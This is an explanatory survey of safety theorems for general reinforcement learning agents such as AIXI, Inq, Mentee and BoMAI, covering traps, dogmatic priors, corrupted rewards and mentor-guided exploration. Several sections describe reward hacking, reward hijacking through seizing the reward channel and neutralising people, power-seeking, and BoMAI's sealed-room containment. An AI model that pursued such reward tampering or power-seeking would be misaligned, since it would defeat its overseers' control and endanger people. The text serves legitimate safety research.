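# Safety theorems from Marcus Hutter's research group at mainstream machine learning venues, and how they were received

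## Background: agents that learn in arbitrary environments

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error. The agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Most of the theory concerns small environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes. General reinforcement learning drops these restrictions and studies what an agent could learn, and how well it could act, in any environment that a computer program could simulate. In 2000, Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University (ANU) and Google DeepMind, introduced AIXI, an idealised agent that is the field's central object of study. Between 2015 and 2026, Hutter, his students and their collaborators proved theorems about when such agents are safe.

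*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised at ANU, sets out much of the framework. Michael Cohen worked on the safety results at ANU, then at Oxford, and later at the University of California, Berkeley. His Oxford thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023), brings several of them together.

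The theorems appeared in venues whose readers mostly do not work on AI safety. The Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) publishes proofs about what a learner can learn and how much data it needs. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) accepts work from all of AI. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) publishes research on probabilistic reasoning and decisions under uncertainty. The Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) publishes full-length articles on all of machine learning.

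### Histories, policies and value

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of all actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives probabilities for the next action, given the history. A world-model $\nu$ is a hypothesis that gives probabilities for the next percept, given the history and the action just taken. The true environment is $\mu$.

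The setting is general because the environment's response can depend on the whole history. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the example of an environment where the agent gets a reward of 1 only when its action is the word "prime" or "composite" and the word correctly describes the number of the current time step. This environment never repeats a situation, yet a short program can describe it.

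To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole future. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, define the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, after history $h_{<t}$, as

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\big[\,r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^2\,r_{t+2}+\cdots \;\big|\; h_{<t}\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected amount when $\pi$ chooses the actions and $\nu$ produces the percepts. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the infinite sum finite. The factor $1-\gamma$ rescales the result so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. Discounting also gives the agent an effective horizon, which *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines as the number of steps after which all later rewards add at most some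 small amount to the value. If that amount is 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon is 459 steps.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which one of two actions is dangerous. Action 1 is harmless and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. (These rewards go above 1, but halving them all would not change the comparison.) With a discount factor of one half, the weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. Always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3, because the chance of receiving the reward also halves at every step. An agent that knew this environment would choose action 1, but the problem is harder for an agent that has to learn how the environment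 works.

### The Bayesian mixture

An agent that does not know $\mu$ can keep many world-models in play and give each of them a weight. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a countable class of world-models, meaning that one could write its members in a numbered list, possibly an endless one. The prior weight $w(\nu)$ is the probability that the agent gives to $\nu$ before it has seen any data. The agent predicts with the weighted average of all the models, the Bayesian mixture $\xi$:

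$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\;\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave that percept, divided by the probability the mixture gave it. Models that predicted the percept better than the mixture did gain weight, and the others lose it.

An agent has two levers and three world-models, A, B and C, with prior weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Under A, the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the right lever gives no reward and does no harm. Under B and C, the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, but a single pull of the right lever brings a reward of 1 at every step forever under B and ends all reward forever under C. The agent pulls the left lever and gets a reward. The mixture gave that outcome a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 ×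 0.9 = 0.70. A's weight therefore falls to 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.70, about 0.357, and the weights of B and C each rise to 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.70, about 0.321. If the left lever keeps giving a reward, the weights change as follows.

| | Before any pull | After 1 payment | After 2 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.236 | 0.003 |
| Weight of B | 0.250 | 0.321 | 0.382 | 0.499 |
| Weight of C | 0.250 | 0.321 | 0.382 | 0.499 |
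| Mixture's probability that the left lever pays next | 0.700 | 0.757 | 0.806 | 0.899 |

Ten pulls on the left nearly rule out A, but no number of pulls there would distinguish B from C.

### AIXI

AIXI is the agent we get when the class contains every computable environment and the weights follow a simplicity prior. Strictly, the class also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. The prior weight is $w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this way of predicting sequences in the 1960s, and Hutter added actions. At every step, AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest value in the mixture $\xi$.

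*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward on average over all the environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI does not necessarily get the highest reward in each environment. It also has no separate rule for exploring. It tries something new only when its beliefs imply that the information would bring enough reward later to make up for any reward it gives up by exploring.

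Nobody can run AIXI, because no algorithm computes $K$, and existing approximations remain impractical. Leike recommends treating AIXI as a description of very capable agents with the engineering left out, and Genewein and colleagues concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Theorems about AIXI and related agents therefore describe the limiting case of unlimited computing power. Impossibility results carry over to real systems fairly well, because faster computers won't solve a problem that an agent with unlimited computing power can't solve. Positive results carry over less easily, because their proofs may rely on computation that no real system can do.

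AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop producing output at some point, because no algorithm can exclude them all in advance. Its probabilities can therefore add up to less than one. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that interpretation and find it just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance.

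### Realizability and what it buys

Nearly all the positive results for Bayesian agents depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment $\mu$ is in the class and has a prior weight above zero. Researchers also call this a grain of truth. The benefit of this assumption takes only a few lines to prove, and the later proofs reuse those lines repeatedly.

The mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is $w(\mu)$ times the true probability. It therefore assigns any history at least $w(\mu)$ times that history's true probability, so the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's probability never exceeds $1/w(\mu)$, however long the history grows. The logarithm of this ratio is the sum of the logarithms of the ratios at each step. The expected value of each step's logarithm is the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another)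 between the true prediction and the mixture's prediction at that step. The expected divergence, summed over all time, is therefore at most $\log 1/w(\mu)$.

In the lever example, the bound on total prediction error is 2 bits if B is true. For AIXI in a world that takes a 100-bit program to describe, it is 100 bits. Because the total error is finite over infinitely many steps, the errors can't stay large, and the predictions must approach the truth. Meulemans and colleagues restate a stronger theorem, proved by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962, that the mixture's probabilities for the entire remaining future, not only the next percept, converge to the true ones with probability 1. Neither argument requires the world to repeat itself or stay the same.

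Leike calls the realizability assumption weak as long as the class is large enough, and points out that current quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories and that a finite volume with finite energy holds a finite amount of information. A well-known gap is that AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI lies outside the first one's class, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. Meulemans and colleagues fix this by constructing a wider class whose worlds can contain agents that reason over that same class. Wyeth and Hutter discuss imprecise probability, which uses a set of distributions instead of a single one. Its advocates favour it as a way to avoid assuming realizability.

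The practical objection is more serious. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a Bayesian agent needs a prior that contains the true world-model, or something close to it, and must be able to compute or approximate the updated weights. A short list of candidate worlds makes the computation possible, but the list is then very unlikely to include the true world. Realizability, the assumption that the prior contains the true world-model, is therefore a strong assumption about any machine that could be built, even though it is a mild one about physics.

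### What the agent never learns

The convergence theorem requires that the same policy generate the actions on both sides of the comparison, so it covers predictions along the path the agent follows. Learning theorists call this on-policy learning. The theorem does not guarantee that predictions converge for actions the agent never takes.

After ten rewards, the agent predicts the left lever almost perfectly but still gives about even odds to paradise and ruin on the right. Staying on the left is worth about 0.90 and pulling the right lever about 0.50, so an agent that maximises expected reward stays on the left. It gets no new evidence about the right lever, so it never switches. If B is true, the agent loses out on 0.1 units of reward at every step, forever. If the prior had instead favoured B over C by nineteen to one, the agent would have pulled the right lever once A was ruled out, accepting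 what it believed was a one-in-twenty chance of ruin. The prior determines the agent's choice in both cases, and an unlucky prior can keep an agent on a bad policy indefinitely.

Leike observes that an agent that explores enough will try every action, so on-policy learning will cover them all. But exploring could also lead the agent into a trap, a situation from which no later action can recover the lost reward. If C is true, the right lever is such a trap, and the agent could learn this only by pulling it.

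### Two doors

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example of the difficulty, called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two doors that look the same. Every later reward is high if it picks one door and low if it picks the other, and it cannot return from the low-reward side.

The usual measure of failure is regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy. Suppose the reference policy always opens the good door, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the agent faces $T$ steps. The good door is on the left in one world and on the right in another. The agent has seen the same things in both worlds before it chooses, so it opens the left door with the same probability $p$ in both. Its expected regret is $(1-p)T$ in the first world and $pT$ in the second. These add up to $T$,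 so every agent has an expected regret of at least $T/2$ in one of the two worlds, which is 500 units of reward over a thousand steps. A better algorithm or a faster computer would not help, because the agent has no data to work with, and tossing a coin only makes the two losses equal. A prior that happens to be right about doors lets the agent do well on average, but it cannot provide a guarantee that holds in both worlds.

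Papers differ in how they compare the agent with the reference policy, which causes a good deal of confusion. One method judges both from the history the agent produced. Once the agent has gone through the bad door, all actions are equally bad, so its regret is zero from then on and the trap no longer counts against it. Asymptotic optimality, for example, requires that the agent's value, from the situations it reaches, approach the best possible value over time. Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent in a trap is, finally, acting optimally. Plaut and colleagues instead follow the agent and the mentor along separate paths, so their measure counts everything behind the right door as a loss for an agent that chose the wrong one.

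### What most learning theory assumes

Most reinforcement learning theory excludes cases like the two doors through the assumptions that usually accompany its standard model, the Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The observation therefore fully describes the present, and is called a state. Textbook results usually assume a finite number of states, so that the agent can return to each of them many times.

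A further assumption excludes traps, so that every mistake is recoverable. Leike distinguishes two versions of this assumption. A process is ergodic if, under any policy, the agent gets from each state to every other state in finite expected time. It is weakly communicating if, for each pair of states, some policy does this. Cohen and colleagues use "ergodic" for roughly the second idea, so its meaning has to be checked wherever it appears.

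Under these conditions, the theory gives strong guarantees. One bound that Leike cites limits the regret after $t$ steps to about $dS\sqrt{At}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the diameter, the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. The bound grows with the square root of time, so the average regret per step that it allows halves whenever the running time quadruples. In the two-door world, no path leads from one side to the other, so the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

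Resets, like ergodicity, let an agent recover from its mistakes. An agent that loses an Atari game starts again, so it has no strong reason to be careful. Leike contrasts this with a robot that drives off a cliff, which may be destroyed and so unable to learn from the mistake.

Theoretical results often survive when their simplifying assumptions are slightly false. Cohen and colleagues argue that the assumption that every mistake is recoverable is different in kind. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise usually does slightly worse than its guarantee when the noise is not Gaussian. An algorithm that relies on mistakes being recoverable can fail completely when one is not, because it was designed to learn by trying things. This is a convincing argument that the assumption is dangerous, but dropping it has a disadvantage. The finite theory yields explicit rates and programs that run, while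 much of the general theory yields neither.

If traps exist, the agent needs knowledge that it did not get by trial. Leike points out that people rely on something similar, since reflexes and upbringing keep them from many fatal mistakes that nobody could learn from by making them. Designers can build this knowledge in, or the agent can ask for it. Some work on constrained decision processes takes the first approach and assumes the agent starts with a policy known to be safe. Hutter's group and the Berkeley researchers mostly study agents with a mentor, a trusted person or policy that can choose an action in the agent's place. In the two-door problem, the agent needs to ask only once if its mentor knows which door to choose. An agent that asked at every step would match its mentor but save no work, so theorems of this kind usually address both how well the agent does, or what it avoids, and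 how rarely it asks.

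## 2011 to 2021: proofs of what such agents cannot guarantee

An agent that never tries the right action may lose reward forever, so theorists looked for agents that explore enough to do well in every computable environment. They proved several impossibility results and also showed that thorough exploration is dangerous, although the early papers were not about safety.

### Asymptotic optimality

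Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally, at least on average, in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI stops exploring in some of them. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other agent could succeed. Their stated aim was artificial general intelligence (an agent that could learn chess or driving from nothing), not safety.

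They defined two versions of the goal. Let $V_\mu^*$ be the value of the best policy in the true environment. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap

$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

goes to zero as $t$ grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can go on making serious mistakes forever, provided they take up a vanishing share of its time. Both versions count an agent stuck in a trap as optimal, which Lattimore and Hutter thought probably unavoidable for any agent that has to learn in a world with traps.

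They proved that no policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, under any computable discounting. Suppose an agent can choose "up", which always gives a reward of 1/2, or "down", which gives none. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 29 steps carry about a quarter of the total weight, so an agent about to choose "down" 29 times in a row has a value of at most 3/8. A strongly optimal agent's value must approach 1/2, so after some time $T$ it never again chooses "down" 29 times in a row. A second environment is identical except that, after time $T$, 29 consecutive "downs" unlock a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent has the same experience in both environments and never finds this reward. Its value stays at 1/2 or less, while always choosing "down" would have a value of about 3/4.

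Weak optimality is harder to rule out. No computable policy achieves it, because a computable environment can simulate the policy and reward only actions that the policy does not choose. If the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, even an uncomputable policy can fail, because it would have to explore for stretches as long as its life so far. With a fixed discount factor, however, Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal policy. It goes through a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were true. At step $n$, with probability $1/n$, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts $\log n$ steps, without checking whether any of them might be fatal. There are about 14 bursts in the first million steps, and they never stop altogether.

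Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, later achieved strong asymptotic optimality in all computable probabilistic environments, for agents with a bounded horizon. They presented this as a result about performance. Their agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. The 2011 impossibility proof does not apply to Inq, because it covers only policies that choose one definite action for each history. Inq randomises, so it can keep exploring forever with a probability that shrinks towards zero, and the expected loss of reward at any one step shrinks too.

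### The dogmatic prior

AIXI's prior weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the programming language (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine). For pure prediction the choice matters little, because changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (COLT 2015) that AIXI has no such guarantee, and that an unlucky choice can make it follow almost any policy, however foolish. Their stated motive was the old question of which universal machine to use, not safety.

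The construction starts from any computable policy $\pi$ (the "dogma"), the ordinary mixture $\xi$, and a small threshold $\varepsilon$, such as 0.1.

1. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent does what $\pi$ would do. At the first departure from $\pi$, the environment switches to a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
2. Form a new mixture, $\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. It still gives every computable environment some positive weight, so it is a legitimate universal prior and realizability holds.
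3. Let the agent follow $\pi$. Both $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule never moves weight from one to the other. The agent's belief in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, about 0.91, and its belief in $\xi$ at about 0.09.
4. Compare the options. Disobeying is worth nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, about 0.09. Obeying is worth whatever $\xi$ expects from $\pi$. If that is above 0.1, the action that $\pi$ recommends is the only optimal one.

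The agent therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as the expected value of doing so under the ordinary mixture stays above $\varepsilon$, which can be forever. If that value falls below $\varepsilon$, the agent has little to lose by deviating and may do so. The designer of the prior can make $\varepsilon$ as small as they like, and for an agent with a finite lifetime, some prior determines every action it takes.

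Leike and Hutter give the example of a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, for an average reward of 1/3 per step, although guessing at random would average 1/2. The prior does this by making AIXI expect to lose future reward if it deviates, so it works only on an agent that values future reward. With a horizon of one step, AIXI predicts well whatever its prior. Leike later extended the proof to classes that do not contain the mixture itself, by pairing each environment with a modified copy that has much more prior weight and penalizes deviation from the policy.

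One could object that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the machine behind it is unnatural, but they had no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposed test requires that a machine and a reference machine can each simulate the other with a short extra program. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the dogmatic machine needs at most 4 extra bits to run the ordinary machine. The reverse translation needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, so a dogmatic machine with a simple policy passes easily. The test also requires choosing the reference machine, which was the original problem.

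The result undermined claims that AIXI is optimal. AIXI's top average score depends on the prior that weights the average, and with a suitable prior "do nothing" scores almost as high as any policy can. AIXI was also known to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy one can define an environment that rewards it and punishes a given rival.

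The authors attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. Adding exploration solves it, and an agent called BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn enough, is weakly asymptotically optimal for any choice of universal machine. But they point out in closing that BayesExp must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

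### The corrupted reward channel

These results assume that the reward signal is accurate. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, including Hutter and Orseau, dropped that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, published at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2017. Safety was an explicit motive, and they warn that reward corruption could be disastrous in highly intelligent agents. In one of their examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, so it scored well but lost every race. In another, an imaginary house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

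Their model is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, which is much narrower than a general environment. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

In most states $C_s$ may leave the reward unchanged, but in the shower state it changes every reward to 1. Regret counts only true reward, and the reference policy is the best policy for an agent that knows the true rewards.

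The impossibility theorem shows that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Any world has a mirror image in which a state worth $x$ is worth $1-x$ and the corruption function compensates, so that the observed rewards are the same. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, so its true rewards in the two add up to exactly $t$ after $t$ steps, and any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. The argument has the same form as the one about the two doors, except that here the agent can visit every state as often as it likes and still learn nothing about true reward.

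Some restriction on the corruption is therefore necessary. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers may have made certain states safe from corruption, and that at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. To make the task easier still, they let the agent reach every state and stay there, and assume that high rewards are common. Even so, in some worlds with two corrupt states, an ordinary Bayesian reward maximiser has an average regret per step of $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.

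More surprisingly, an agent that tries to maximise true reward, and uses observed reward only as evidence about it, does equally badly under almost any prior. After exploring, it settles on the state it believes has the highest true reward. It would make the same observations in another world where that state has the lowest true reward and a state that looked worthless has a true reward of 1, so it cannot tell which world it is in.

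#### Richer data

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the only evidence about a corrupt state comes from that state itself. Everitt and colleagues propose giving the agent feedback about states other than the one it is in, which they call decoupled feedback. The agent can then learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. With more than $2q$ states, at most $q$ reports are wrong, so the majority is right.

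Suppose there are two states, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent sees a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent instead gets a report on both rewards in each state, and both reports give 0 and 1, it can rule out any other answer, because both states would have to be corrupt.

Under these conditions, the average regret of the agent that maximises true reward goes to zero. The time bound in the proof is finite but enormous, about 330 billion steps for 25 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 5, because the agent explores by random walk. Training on stories about human values could plausibly meet the conditions, because stories can describe almost any state from almost anywhere. So could training with a supervisor, who can evaluate situations while the agent is back in the laboratory. Inferring a person's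 goals from their actions is a borderline case, since those actions mostly carry information about nearby states. These results concern corruption that depends on where the agent is, such as a faulty sensor. A supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere would defeat a majority vote.

#### Randomised choice

When richer data are not available, the agent can optimise less hard. Jessica Taylor had proposed quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from its best options instead of taking the single best one. In the version of Everitt and colleagues, the agent visits every state, picks at random one whose observed reward is at least $\delta$, and stays there. With $|S|$ states and the best choice of $\delta$, its average regret is at most

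$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. The guarantee depends on good states being much more common than corrupt ones and on the agent being able to stay where it is. The bound for the general case can be much weaker.

The experiments compared Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state, with a softened version that chooses more randomly and with three quantilising agents. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps on a small grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, between one and four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1.

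| Agent | Observed reward, 1 goal | True reward, 1 goal | True reward, 2 goals | True reward, 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

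Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did far better when there were several goals, but their results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.45. With one goal, the agent at $\delta = 0.8$ earned only 0.049. For 25 states with one corrupt, the theorem would guarantee at least 0.64, but it does not cover this grid because most tiles give little reward. Randomising made the agents robust here only when there were enough good alternatives to the corrupt tile.

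### Exploration and destruction

"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" (2021) returned to asymptotic optimality, this time with safe exploration as its stated subject. Asymptotic optimality had seemed a modest requirement, but Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that meets it in a dangerous world will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

Under the theorem, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which following some fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which the authors call incapacitation. The result is almost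 the same for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but an event is accessible only if the situation recurs in a positive fraction of all time steps.

The proof needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: the agent's value never approaches 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. The main step is a lemma that the agent must try everything. Suppose that in some recurring situation the agent takes a certain action only five times. A second environment matches the true one until the sixth attempt and gives the maximum reward forever after it. This environment is computable, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in it. But the agent never makes the sixth attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments and its value stays below 1, while the value of making that attempt is exactly 1. The gap between these values never closes, which contradicts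 asymptotic optimality. Induction extends the argument from single actions to plans of any finite length.

If each attempt at a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 500 separate attempts is below 0.7%. The agent will make infinitely many attempts, so it will eventually be destroyed. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, still cite this result as a basic reason not to let an agent explore on its own.

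The conclusion is a little weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem gives no timescale, so the destructive attempt could come at any time. The conclusion also holds if somebody permanently removes the danger, and calling that incapacitation takes a further argument. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word would not suit a chess program, which never could destroy itself. For an agent in the real world, they argue, losing every means of self-destruction would mean losing many ordinary abilities, since even a pen gives a person such a means. This argument is plausible, but it rests on examples and is not part of the proof.

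The No Heaven assumption matters less than it seems, because Inq, BayesExp and a third known agent, based on Thompson sampling, try everything whether or not it holds. The Thompson sampling agent repeatedly draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. The theorem depends more on the requirement that the agent succeed in every computable environment, including those that reward an absurd act on its thousandth repetition. The theorem would not apply to an agent that could rule out such environments in advance, but that agent would need knowledge it had not acquired by trial.

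The result does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent that has a safe action worth 1/2 and another worth 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the change never happening. With a discount factor of 0.9, one early try of the second action raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it explores. If a try at step 100 fails, the agent becomes 102/103 sure that the change will never happen, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. It then stops trying for good, and if the change comes at step 1,000, it never finds out. Cohen and colleagues consider such caution reasonable; one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, and never tested it. But the dogmatic prior shows that an agent may also stop exploring for a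 bad reason.

### Handing exploration to a mentor

The two sets of results together imply that an agent that relies on its prior may never correct it, while one that explores enough to correct any prior will eventually try something fatal. Cohen and colleagues responded by leaving exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, either maximises expected reward under its current beliefs or defers to the mentor. An earlier agent from the group, with a shorter planning horizon, had already explored this way. The mentor need not be an expert, but it must be someone we trust not to cause the disaster in question.

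Other researchers had proposed letting a person veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better than deferring to a mentor if the person can recognise the danger. In complex environments, however, a person might fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions when an agent begins it, yet never carry it out themselves because it is complicated and unfamiliar. Deferring to a mentor requires only that the mentor act safely.

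The difficult part is deciding when to defer. For periods of every length, Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn, about the environment and about the mentor's policy, if the mentor takes over. It measures this by the KL divergence between its later beliefs and its present ones. The more it expects to learn, the higher the query probability. The authors prove two things, assuming realizability for both the environment and the mentor's policy, priors with finite entropy and a bounded horizon:

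- The query probability goes to zero. If it kept returning above some positive level, the agent would gain an infinite amount of information in total, but a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to gain.
- Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Once it has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it predicts the results of the mentor's policy correctly, and it predicts the results of its own actions correctly as well. If its own policy were persistently worse, it would notice and switch.

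The authors tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 0.2 chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, the Thompson sampling agent and the mentor itself, and it deferred on about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

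Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but its other actions have no such guarantee. The authors acknowledge that, while maximising reward, it may generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself. The performance theorem would not reflect this loss, because it compares Mentee and the mentor on the same history.

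## 2019 to 2021: an agent with no incentive to seek power outside its room

Even when a mentor does all the exploring, a capable agent might find that the surest way to a high reward is to take control of the reward signal and of anyone who could interfere with it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), which appeared at AAAI in 2020, presents an agent that would gain nothing from such a plan. Like the later Mentee, this agent explores through a mentor, but it has a shorter planning horizon.

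### Why a reward maximiser would want power

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that very different goals lead capable agents to similar intermediate aims. Cohen and colleagues call this the instrumental convergence thesis and summarise it as the claim that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, meaning a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals. A reinforcement learner that took over the world and neutralised everyone who might stop it could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life. Cohen and colleagues call this reward hijacking and stress that it is the correct behaviour for an agent whose only aim is reward, not a malfunction.

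*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer journal version, applies the argument to AIXI. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some policy would let AIXI seize the computer and keep the right key pressed, AIXI would then find that policy and follow it. The argument is informal, and the earlier results weaken it a little, though not in a way anyone would want to rely on for safety. AIXI may not learn from its data what would happen under plans it has never tried, and a dogmatic prior can hold it to almost any policy.

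### The room

The agent is called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with one door and a human operator inside. At each step it prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types back a short text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts $m$ steps, and BoMAI's objective counts only the reward it collects before the current episode ends.

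The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, but the computer ends the episode before the door opens. It fills the remaining steps with rewards of 0 and empty observations. The next episode begins only when an operator is back in the room and the door is locked.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI has been earning 0.8 per step. At step 60 it could persuade the operator to leave and carry out some scheme outside. It would then lose 40 × 0.8 = 32 units of reward, and the scheme could not make up for the loss, because every reward BoMAI tries to maximize is fixed by the time the door opens. AIXI would accept the same loss if it expected the scheme to bring enough reward later. BoMAI may still seek power inside the room, for instance over the operator's opinions, but it has no incentive to seek power outside.

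The operator is present so that people can set BoMAI tasks that no program can grade, such as proposing a research agenda, and not as a safety measure.

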